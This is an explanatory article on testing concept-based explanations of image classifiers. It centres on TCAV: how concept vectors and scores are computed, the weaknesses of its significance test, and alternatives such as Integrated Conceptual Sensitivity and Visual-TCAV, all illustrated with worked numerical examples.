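# Testing Concept-Based Explanations of Image Classifiers Against Human Judgement

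## What does a concept-based explanation claim?

A concept-based explanation attributes an image classifier's answer to properties that people can name and recognise in pictures. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as zebra, fire engine or police van. In the explanation "It answered zebra because of the stripes", the concept is "striped". The best-known method for producing such explanations is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It scores how much a concept chosen by the user matters to a class. Later methods search a network for concepts automatically, or build classifiers that must score a list of named concepts before predicting a class (concept bottleneck models).

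People want these explanations because a classifier learns its rule from labelled pictures, and the rule can be bad without anyone having written it down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that researchers deliberately trained badly. They taught it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf picture had snow in the background and no husky picture did. The classifier labels a picture "wolf" if it has snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training pictures but isn't a valid reason for it.

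### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels is 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), explains one simple way to turn these numbers into an answer, the linear classifier. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, with a separate set of weights for each class. The lecture's worked example is a picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The same calculation with the weights for "cat" gives −96.8, so the classifier chooses "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the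 scores fit the labels.

Geometrically, every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input, and a two-class linear classifier divides that space with a flat boundary. The classifier's weights form an arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the side where the score is higher. A concept activation vector is the arrow for a classifier that separates pictures showing a concept from pictures that do not.

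Flat boundaries cannot separate some classes. For example, no straight line can separate two classes if one fills two opposite quadrants of a plane and the other fills the remaining two. A neural network can separate such classes by stacking many linear steps with a simple non-linear step between them, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Each step is a layer, and the numbers it produces for a picture are its activations. In the network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) examined in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a layer of 4,096 activations feeds a last layer of 1,000 outputs, one for each class.

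We can split a network at any layer into an encoder, which turns pixels into activations, and a head, which turns activations into a class. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes this split formally. Concept methods work where the two parts meet. In the wolf classifier, the encoder is the early part of Inception, a network Google had already trained, and the head is a linear classifier fitted to the 20 photographs.

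The last layer outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the program raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. In a three-class example from Batra's course slides, logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and after division 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Explanations usually concern the logit because, as Simonyan and colleagues note, a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. In Batra's example, lowering the middle logit from 5.1 to 3.2 raises the first class's probability from 0.13 to about 0.50, although its own logit has not changed.

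The gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input number changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weights, so raising the second pixel in the four-pixel picture by 1 raises the dog score by 1.3, whatever the other pixels are. In a deep network the rates differ from picture to picture, so Simonyan and colleagues use a linear approximation of the network near one picture: score ≈ w · picture + b, where w is the gradient at that picture. The approximation holds for small changes but may not hold for large ones, such as swapping a whole field of snow for grass. TCAV takes the gradient with respect to a layer's activations instead of the pixels.

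### Where the network looks, and what it finds there

A saliency map shows the gradient of one class's logit with respect to every pixel in an image. Simonyan and colleagues compute this gradient, take its absolute value, keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel and display the result as brightness. The brightest pixels are those where a small change moves the logit most. Later methods compute the importance of pixels in other ways, but they also produce a heat map laid over one photograph.

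For the husky on snow, a good map would light up the lower part of the picture, but it would not show what the classifier responds to there. Most viewers would conclude that it responds to snow, though the same bright patch would appear if it responded to paleness, a smooth texture, the absence of grass or the dog's paws. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker. A heat map picks out the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape was decisive, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares two maps of one dog photograph. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other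 the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same.

Concept explanations were an attempt to fill this gap. According to Kim and colleagues, a network's state is a long list of pixel values and activations, whereas people think in properties such as "striped" or "curly", so an explanation has to translate between the two. They define a concept by example, so a set of pictures of curly hair and curly textures stands for "curly". Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, defend this choice by arguing that people also reason by grouping similar examples. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) aims to show what the model recognises in a region and how much that contributes to each output. This claims much more than a heat map does, and it needs more kinds of evidence.

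### Presence, encoding and reliance

Suppose someone explains the wolf classifier's mistake by saying it answered "wolf" because of the snow. This explanation combines three claims: there is snow in the photograph, the classifier's activations carry information about the snow, and the answer depends on it.

A concept is present in an image if people looking at the image say it is there. It is encoded if it can be read off a layer's activations, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. The classifier relies on the concept if changing it and nothing else would change the output.

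A photograph can contain snow that the network does not encode. For example, if a classifier first crops the photograph tightly to the dog's face, the snow never reaches the network, even though anyone shown the whole picture will say there is snow in it.

Snow can also be encoded without the classifier relying on it. Imagine a layer with only two activations, one that rises with the amount of snow and one that rises with the pointedness of the ears, and a head that computes the husky logit as 4 × ears + 0 × snow. The amount of snow can be read perfectly from this layer, but changing it has no effect on the logit. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general proposition that a read-out may recover a property from a classifier's internal representation even though setting that property to any value leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

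A classifier can also rely on a concept that is absent from the picture. The wolf classifier relies on snow even when it handles a husky on grass, since adding snow to that picture would flip the answer. It would probably classify a husky on pale sand as "wolf" too, because it responds to any light background at the bottom of the picture. A direction in the activations that an analyst has labelled "snow" might well respond to the sand. People would correctly say that the picture contains no snow. The label would be wrong, but the direction could still be a real part of how the classifier works.

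To test encoding, researchers train a small second classifier, a probe, to predict the concept from a layer's activations. The method in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) fits one probe for each concept at each layer of an image network, using logistic regression, a standard linear classifier that outputs a probability. The probe is linear because a more powerful one can compute things that the network never computed, or memorise its training examples. A linear probe can do roughly what the network's next layer can, and *Use and usability* (2026) gives this as the usual reason for treating linearly readable information as stored in a usable format. The answer therefore depends on the kind of probe. Terminology varies. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* uses "encoding" to mean only that statistical information about a property exists, and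 "decodability" to mean that a given family of read-outs can recover the property with a small enough error.

A network may contain usable information that it does not use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that probing can miss this because the probe and the original model are trained in separate steps, and the probe's result does not take the original model's task into account. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, include among their principles the distinction between information that a network represents and information that its later computation uses. They propose removing or altering the information and checking whether the later stages change as expected. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to vision networks and treats intervention as the stronger test.

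Hu and colleagues point out that when an intervention disables a component, the effect also reflects how the rest of the network responds to the damage, so one observed effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. Claiming reliance means claiming that the output depends on the concept. Fully explaining how the network gets from the concept to the output is a further task.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

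Researchers often grade explanations on plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The paper is about language models, but its definitions also apply to image classifiers. In the husky mistake, "It answered wolf because of the pointed ears and the grey coat" is plausible but unfaithful. The explanation "It answered wolf because the bottom of the picture is pale" is faithful, even though it sounds like a poor reason for calling anything a wolf.

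An explanation can agree with a model's answers and still be unfaithful to the model. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model built on race could reproduce most of the predictions. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly believe that the first uses race.

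Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Asking people to judge an explanation therefore measures its plausibility. Checking whether people perform better with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

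This argument applies to encoding and reliance, which are facts about the network, but not to presence. People can tell whether there is snow in a photograph by looking, and for ordinary visible properties their answer is what "presence" means. Human judgement can therefore directly test one part of a concept explanation, its claim about what is in the picture.

Questionnaires easily blur this distinction. In a user study in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers see an image, a prediction and the explanations for it, and rate three statements from 1 to 5. One statement is that the explanations "faithfully describe the image", which is about whether the concepts are present in the image, despite the word "faithfully". Another is that there is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction. The volunteers can't see inside the network, so their ratings of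 that statement can only reflect how reasonable the connection seems to them.

Faithfulness has to be measured in some other way, and there is no single agreed method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Measuring it is difficult because, although every number inside a network can be inspected, nobody can simply look up which reasons those numbers represent in terms a person could name. Jacovi and Goldberg add that no explanation simpler than the model can be perfectly faithful, and they argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

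### One picture or a whole class, chosen concepts or discovered ones

Saliency maps explain one picture at a time. Kim and colleagues ask what a user should conclude from two maps for two cat photographs, one of which has brighter ears. The user cannot tell from them how much ears matter to the class "cat" and would have to inspect many more pictures to find out. TCAV instead gives a class-wide explanation, a single number for a concept and a class. But "snow matters for wolf" may be true of the class without explaining why the classifier gave its answer for a particular wolf on grass. People judge whether a concept is present in single images, so to compare their judgement with a class-wide explanation, someone has to collect many such judgements and calculate how often the concept occurs in pictures of that class.

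Explanations also differ in where their concepts come from. In TCAV, the user supplies the concepts and example pictures of them. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that the list of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may fail to think of the right one. A user who tests "pointed ears", "grey fur" and "forest" on the wolf classifier will not learn about the snow. They instead use an algorithm to group pieces of images that produce similar activations, and name the groups afterwards.

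Discovery of this kind starts from something the network does respond to, so the doubt is about whether the name is right. If a group contains patches of snow, a few of pale sand and one of white carpet, calling it "snow" is an interpretation, and another person might call it "pale ground". Achtibat and colleagues found units in a bird classifier that they called "red spot" and "black eyes", and they acknowledge that these names rest on their subjective understanding of the example images.

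## How does Kim and colleagues' method score a concept?

TCAV gives each pair of concept and class a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the class's pictures for which moving the network's activations at one chosen layer slightly towards the concept would raise the class logit. The user does not have to alter or retrain the network, and Kim and colleagues designed the method for people who may know little about machine learning.

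### From example pictures to a direction

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network classifies an image as "zebra". The analyst collects pictures of striped things, which need not include zebras, and a set of random comparison pictures. "Striped" does not have to be one of the network's classes. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for Captum, a software library of explanation tools, uses 120 pictures each of striped, zigzagged and dotted textures from a public collection called Broden. Comparison pictures are easier to collect because nobody has to label them. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, draw them at random from the network's training images.

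Next the analyst picks a layer, runs both sets of pictures through the network up to that layer and records the activations. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images when the method appeared, a layer's activations form a block with a width, a height and a number of channels. TCAV flattens this block into one long list. A layer 14 wide and 14 high with 512 channels gives 100,352 numbers for each picture.

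The analyst then fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets of lists apart. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original code offers logistic regression but by default uses a linear support vector machine, which fits the flat boundary with the widest margin between the sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the arrow of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the concept's side.

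Suppose there are only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the fitted classifier labels a picture "striped" when 3a₁ + 4a₂ − 10 is positive. Its weights form a vector of length 5, (3, 4), and dividing by 5 gives the CAV, (0.6, 0.8). We can use the CAV to rank two pictures by how far they lie in the striped direction, but not to tell whether either is striped, because it leaves out the constant −10.

These steps don't guarantee that the direction represents "striped". With 100,352 activations per picture and only a few hundred pictures, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two groups perfectly, even two groups of random pictures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a random set of images also produces a CAV, which is why they include a significance test.

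### From a direction to a score

The analyst now turns to pictures of zebras. For each one, the program computes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations and takes its dot product with the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, h is the rest of the network up to the zebra logit, and v is the CAV. The result is the concept sensitivity. We would get the same number by adding a tiny amount ε of v to the activations, dividing the change in the logit by ε, and letting ε shrink towards zero. This step changes the activations rather than the photograph, and there may be no photograph that would produce the shifted values.

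Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and five zebra pictures. For the first, the sensitivity is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0.

| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity S | S above 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.14 | no |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | yes |

The TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity, which is 4 out of 5, or 0.8. The mean sensitivity is 0.68.

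The score depends on the sign of each sensitivity but not its size. Picture 2 counts as much as picture 4, although its sensitivity is fifty times smaller. If picture 2's gradient were (0.2, −0.2) instead of (0.2, −0.1), its sensitivity would be −0.04 and the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, while the mean sensitivity would barely change, from 0.68 to 0.66. Dividing all five sensitivities by a thousand would leave the score at 0.8. So a score of 0.8 means that stripes shift the classifier's output in the same direction for most zebra pictures, but it doesn't measure how much they shift it.

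Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, read scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as mainly positive, neutral and mainly negative influence. They also point out that the definition treats zero sensitivity as negative. A concept that has no effect on any picture therefore gets a score of 0, the same as one that counts against the class in every picture. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because stripes might strongly raise the logit for half the zebra pictures and strongly lower it for the rest, or barely change it for any of them.

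Kim and colleagues chose the share of sensitivities that are positive because it is easy to interpret across a whole class, but they note that one could use a measure that takes their size into account. The Captum library lets users aggregate the sensitivities by sign or by magnitude, according to *TCAV NLP*, its tutorial on text classifiers.

### Layers close to the output

The five gradients in the table differ because the rest of that imaginary network is not linear. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same list of weights, w, for every picture. The sensitivity is then always w · v, so the score from one CAV can only be 1 or 0. With w = (1, 0.5) and the same v as before, every picture has a sensitivity of 1.0 and the score is 1, whether the pictures show zebras or anything else.

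Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove this as a theorem in *E-TCAV* and note that it usually applies to the average-pooling layer near the end of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three common families of image network. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) leave such layers out of their tests in *Explaining Explainability* for the same reason.

Published scores for these layers can still fall between 0 and 1, because researchers fit the CAV several times and average the scores. Aslam and colleagues fitted a "necktie" vector 30 times for a network that sorts faces by hair colour, and scored it for the class "not blonde". With the support vector machine, the scores at the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50 averaged 0.967 with a standard deviation of 0.183, which matches 29 ones and one zero. At the last block of an Inception V3, the average was 0.533 and the standard deviation 0.507,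 which matches 16 ones and 14 zeros. The 0.533 is the share of fits that scored 1, not the share of pictures in which neckties raise the logit, because each fit gives the same result for every picture.

The effect sets in gradually. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) use a related score of their own and find that it moves steadily away from neutral in layers closer to the output. They attribute this to the rest of the network becoming more nearly linear. This makes it hard to choose a layer, because Nicolson and colleagues also find that linear classifiers generally recognise concepts better in later layers.

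A linear head also shows how a concept can get a high score without having any influence. The imaginary head described earlier computes the husky logit as 4 × ears + 0 × snow, so its gradient, with snow written first, is (0, 4) for every picture. A perfect snow vector, (1, 0), has a sensitivity of zero and a score of 0. But a vector fitted to a limited set of pictures will tilt a little. A vector of (0.995, 0.1) gives a sensitivity of 0.4 and a score of 1, while (0.995, −0.1) gives a sensitivity of −0.4 and a score of 0. Which random pictures happen to be drawn can determine which score the concept gets.

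### The significance test

To guard against such accidents, Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, using the same concept pictures but different random ones each time. Each fit gives a TCAV score. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average of these scores differs from 0.5 by more than their scatter would explain. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They set that number at two, so a conventional threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. They report only the CAVs that pass this test.

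Random vectors score 0.5 on average because each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing a vector reverses the sign of every sensitivity. In the five-zebra example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 and its reverse, (−0.6, −0.8), scores 0.2, for an average of 0.5.

The test works well on the snow vector. If the tilts are equally likely to go either way, about half the fits score 1 and half score 0, so the average is close to 0.5 and the analyst drops the concept. Kim and colleagues report that at one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the test removed it.

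Practice varies. The usage example on Kim and colleagues' code page sets the number of random experiments to 2. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 vectors for each concept and require a p-value below 0.01. They compare the vectors' scores with those of vectors fitted to one random set against another, instead of with a fixed 0.5, though they find that the random vectors' average score is often very close to 0.5.

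A concept can pass the test even when its effect is small. Suppose 500 fits average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average lies about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 and passes easily. With more fits, smaller departures from 0.5 become significant. Running many tests also makes it more likely that some irrelevant concepts pass by chance. An analyst who tries three concepts at nine layers runs 27 tests for one class. If all 27 combinations were irrelevant, even a well-behaved test with a threshold of 0.025 would pass about 0.7 of them on average, so correcting for two tests is not enough.

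A more serious problem is that the test compares averages, while individual meaningless directions can score far from 0.5. If we turn the arrow v through the full circle in the five-zebra example, about 83 per cent of directions score either 0.8 or 0.2, so a score of 0.8 for "striped" is not unusual there. Yet the 500 striped vectors share their concept pictures, so they would probably point in similar directions and nearly all score 0.8, and the t-test result would be highly significant. Comparing them with the average of random vectors would not help, because that average is still 0.5.

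Pfau and colleagues found signs of this in practice. They tested two concepts that seemed irrelevant to their classes, colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, at several layers of GoogLeNet. TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect every time. They proposed a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the example pictures, fits a vector to the shuffled labels, and counts how often such vectors score at least as far from neutral as the real one. With this test, their own method had false positive rates of 5 per cent for colour and 13 per cent for texture, and produced no false positives after they corrected for the number of tests. They attribute the difference largely to the t-test, which underestimates how widely the scores of meaningless vectors spread.

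With the permutation test alone, TCAV still had a false positive rate of 60 per cent on the shark pairing before correction. Pfau and colleagues' method also measures sensitivity differently, by taking a step of fixed size and recomputing the class probability, and this seems to account for some of the improvement. Their rates depend on the assumption that colour is irrelevant to how GoogLeNet classifies aprons. They admit they cannot check this and chose the pairs because they seemed unrelated, but a test that passes every combination cannot be screening out much.

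This kind of test can't show that a vector has the wrong name. The 500 fits use different random pictures but the same concept pictures, so if all the striped pictures are also black and white, all 500 vectors may point partly towards "black and white" and still give similar scores. The network can also learn two concepts together during training, and new random pictures won't separate them. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. The vector for "red" then pointed partly towards "triangle", and "red" scored high for the class "striped triangles". The network classified all 2,374 striped-triangle test pictures correctly, and the researchers conclude that it probably wasn't using red at all.

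### Comparing related concepts

Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To distinguish such concepts, Kim and colleagues use a relative CAV, which they get by fitting the classifier to separate one concept from another instead of from random pictures. With more than two concepts, they separate each from all the others combined. For example, they get the vector for stripes by separating striped pictures from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones.

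For example, suppose that a layer has two activations, which average (0, 0) for random pictures, (3, 1) for striped pictures and (3, −1) for dotted pictures. The first activation responds to any texture, and the second distinguishes stripes from dots. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the unit vector from one average to the other instead of fitting a classifier. Against random pictures, the striped vector is (0.95, 0.32) and the dotted vector is (0.95, −0.32). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0.8. If the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 1) for every picture, the sensitivity is 1.27 for stripes and 0.63 for dots, and both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.

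If we compare stripes directly with dots, the vector for stripes is (0, 1) and the vector for dots is (0, −1). The sensitivities are now 1 and −1, and the scores are 1 and 0. These relative vectors capture only what distinguishes stripes from dots.

A relative score therefore depends as much on the other concepts in the comparison as on the concept being scored, and is hard to interpret without knowing them. When there are only two concepts, one vector is the reverse of the other, so their scores add up to 1 unless some pictures have a sensitivity of exactly zero. In the example, dots raise the zebra logit compared with random pictures, but their relative score is 0 because stripes raise it more.

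### Checking that a vector matches its name

To check whether their vectors stood for the intended concepts, Kim and colleagues first sorted the pictures in a class by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and the CAV, then looked at those with the highest and lowest values. They had not used any of these pictures to fit the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which they suggest may relate to the ties or suits a CEO might wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

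Kim and colleagues also used CAVs to generate images. Starting from a random image, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to push the layer's activations as far as possible along the CAV. They call this "empirical deep dream", after a technique that other researchers had used to visualise single neurons. They show the resulting patterns for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and conclude that the vectors reflect the underlying concepts.

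Kim and colleagues judged both of these checks by eye. They knew which concept each vector was supposed to represent, chose which examples to show in the main text, and report no ratings from anyone who didn't know the answer. If a "CEO" vector ranks pinstriped cloth highest, it might represent business suits rather than CEOs, which the network could have picked up from the clothes in the CEO photographs. Kim and colleagues are aware of this possibility and suggest using the sorting to reveal biases in the example pictures.

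For the remaining check, Kim and colleagues measured how often the linear classifier told concept pictures from comparison pictures in a test set they had held out, a third the size of the set used for fitting. Accuracy was high in every layer for simple concepts such as colours, but rose towards the later layers for people and objects. This agrees with earlier findings that early layers respond to edges and other simple features and later layers combine them. Nicolson and colleagues find a similar pattern in their own networks, and study only vectors whose classifiers reach at least 90 per cent accuracy.

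Held-out accuracy depends only on the labels of the pictures, not on anyone's impression of the result. It rules out a vector that fits only its training examples, which is a real risk with 100,352 activations. It measures encoding, so it leaves open whether the network uses the concept. It also leaves open whether the vector's name is right. If the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric and the random ones are street scenes, a classifier could score highly on new pictures from the same two sources by telling close-ups from scenes.

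### Results for GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two Google networks that were then widely used, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They scored concepts at every layer of GoogLeNet and at the last three layers of Inception V3, mostly with relative CAVs. None of the concepts was among the networks' class labels.

Many of the results were unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept from an image search and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. Other results suggested bias. "Female" scored high for aprons, and one racial group scored high for ping-pong balls, although neither network had learned from labels for gender or race. The signal for race grew stronger in layers closer to the output, whereas texture already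 affected the zebra scores in earlier layers.

Kim and colleagues also made tiny calculated changes to the pixels of two pictures, one essentially random noise and the other a photograph of something other than a zebra, so that a network classified both as zebras. The spread of TCAV scores for "striped" differed between these pictures and real zebras. They suggest that an unusual spread might be a sign of tampering, but they don't claim to have built a defence.

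The results for fire engines and zebras could be checked only against common sense. Nobody had independent evidence that GoogLeNet uses red to recognise fire engines, and a high score for red would look just as reasonable if the network actually relied on ladders and wheels. The results for arms and ping-pong balls have more support, because they agree with earlier work that used other methods. In 2015, researchers at Google had generated images of what a network associates with dumbbells, and an arm appeared holding the weight. But people had judged those images by eye as well. Kim and colleagues knew roughly what the right answer was only in a separate experiment, in which they added captions to the training pictures.

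In the apron result, the relative score for "female" compares that concept with the other concepts tested, using only pictures labelled "apron". It does not measure how many of those pictures show a woman, or test whether the network would miss an apron worn by a man.

Pfau and colleagues later repeated two of the GoogLeNet experiments. Every TCAV result was significant in their version, so the t-test did not rule out any concepts, whereas Kim and colleagues had used it to remove "dotted". The permutation test, applied to Pfau and colleagues' own scores, accepted some layers and rejected others. They could not tell which results were right, because nobody knows, for instance, whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise a zebra.

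## How else can a concept's importance be measured?

"Importance" can mean how the logit would respond to slightly more of a concept, or how much of the present logit the concept accounts for. TCAV uses the first meaning, and the two can disagree completely. Suppose the zebra logit is min(s, 1), where s is the amount of stripes in the activations. The logit rises with s until it saturates at s = 1, so a zebra picture with s = 3 has a derivative of 0. If every zebra picture has s above 1, the TCAV score for stripes is 0, yet removing the stripes would take the logit from 1 to 0. Smoothing the count of pictures with positive derivatives, as Schnoor and colleagues' α-TCAV does, would not recover this drop, because the derivatives themselves are 0.

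A large derivative can also mislead. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that it may raise the class probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

### Adding up sensitivity along a path

Schrouff and colleagues' alternative is Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). It adapts integrated gradients, an existing method for scoring pixels. The analyst chooses a baseline, which is a list of activations a′ that stands for "no information" or "no concept". The program then moves in a straight line from a′ to the picture's activations a and adds up the sensitivity on the way:

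ICS = ((a − a′) · v) × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(a − a′)) · v dt

The first factor is the distance from the baseline to the picture, measured along the concept's direction, and the second is the average sensitivity along the path. In the stripes example, with a baseline of s = 0, the distance is 3. The sensitivity is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying the two factors gives 1, the full drop.

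Schrouff and colleagues apply the formula to class probabilities instead of logits, and average the results over many pictures to get a score for the whole class. With a fixed baseline, reversing v changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. A positive ICS can therefore mean that the picture has more of a concept that counts for the class than the baseline does, or less of one that counts against it.

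They first tested ICS on artificial pictures of horizontal or vertical bars in red or green. They trained a small network to recognise orientation and confirmed that colour had almost no effect on its output, which changed by only about 0.001 on average when they recoloured a bar. All three layers nevertheless encoded colour perfectly, and plain TCAV found a significant effect of colour in two of them. With a black image as the baseline, ICS was close to 0 for colour. For orientation, it was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

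The second test used photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. One network was trained to name the object and another to name the scene. Schrouff and colleagues took each concept's score in the network that should use it and subtracted its highest score in the network that should not. For plain TCAV, the ideal difference is 0.5, because a concept should score 1 where it is relevant and 0.5 where it is irrelevant. At the last layer of a ResNet-50, the median difference was close to 0 for four of six concepts and 1 for the other two. For ICS, where larger is better, the median ranged from 0.73 to 0.92.

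TCAV had little chance of doing well there, because a single vector near the output usually scores either 0 or 1. ICS also did poorly in the earliest layer they report for that network, with differences between −0.03 and 0.25. They suspect that wide layers and few example pictures produce unreliable vectors. On the bar pictures, cutting the number of examples per activation from 30 to 0.1 reduced the difference from about 0.45 to 0.15. A low ICS can therefore mean either that a concept is unimportant or that its vector is poor.

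In Schrouff and colleagues' results on basketball photographs, TCAV gave the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey the same score of 1, whereas ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. TCAV also gave 0.85 for gender and 0.91 for race, but the ICS values for both were indistinguishable from those of vectors fitted to shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased. The linear classifier for race was only about 75 per cent accurate, compared with about 99 per cent for the ball and the hoop, and this lower accuracy could also have reduced the ICS for race.

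### The choice of baseline

No image is inherently a neutral baseline. The network for bar orientation gives a plain black image a 62 per cent probability of being a vertical bar, and a plain white one 100 per cent. Schrouff and colleagues therefore also tried baselines computed from the picture's own activations. They made one of these by subtracting a multiple λ of the concept vector from the activations. ICS is then the network's output before the subtraction minus its output after it.

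In the stripes example, subtracting 1 lowers s from 3 to 2 and gives an ICS of 0, while subtracting 3 gives an ICS of 1. Subtracting 100 lowers s to −97, so the logit, min(s, 1), is also −97 and the ICS is 98. Using probabilities instead of logits keeps the ICS between −1 and 1, but Schrouff and colleagues caution that every direction starts to look relevant when λ is large. They used λ = 100 for the ResNet-50 results above and left open how to choose it.

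The choice of baseline has a large effect on ICS values. For "bamboo forest" at the last layer, the difference between the two networks was 0.92 with the subtraction baseline, 0.21 with a black image, and 0.03 with a baseline chosen to make the network as undecided as possible. All three pointed to the right network, but an ICS value is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

### A map and a score for one picture

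ICS doesn't show where in a picture the network found the concept. *Visual-TCAV* adds a map that does. The method subtracts the average activations of the comparison pictures from those of the concept examples, then averages the result over all positions in the picture. This leaves one number pₖ for each channel k. At every position, the program multiplies each channel's activation by its number and adds up the products:

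map = max(0, Σₖ pₖ × activationₖ)

It then rescales the map so that values near 1 match strong responses in the concept examples and values near 0 match the comparison pictures. The map doesn't depend on the class, so it can show that the network recognised stripes somewhere without implying that they mattered to the classification.

To score importance, the program computes integrated gradients of the class logit for each channel at each position, starting from activations of zero. It keeps the positive values, rescales them so that they add up to at most 1 for a class, and combines them with the map:

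score = Σ over positions of map × Σₖ pₖ × (integrated gradient)ₖ

Here pₖ is also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, a layer might have two positions and two channels, with p = (1, 0.2). At the left position, the map is 1 and the integrated gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32. At the right position, the map is 0, so that position adds nothing and the concept's score is 0.32.

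The researchers average a concept's importance across 200 pictures to get a score for the whole class. If a concept appears in only some of a class's pictures, as pews do in pictures of churches, they use only pictures that show it. The score for pews therefore measures their importance only in church pictures that contain them.

They checked the scores on networks whose training they controlled. They stamped a letter in a coloured square on pictures of cucumbers (C), taxis (T) and zebras (Z), making five versions of the set with letters on 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the pictures. They trained one network on each version, then tested all five on pictures with the wrong letters. A network that still classified these correctly must have given more weight to the object than to the letter.

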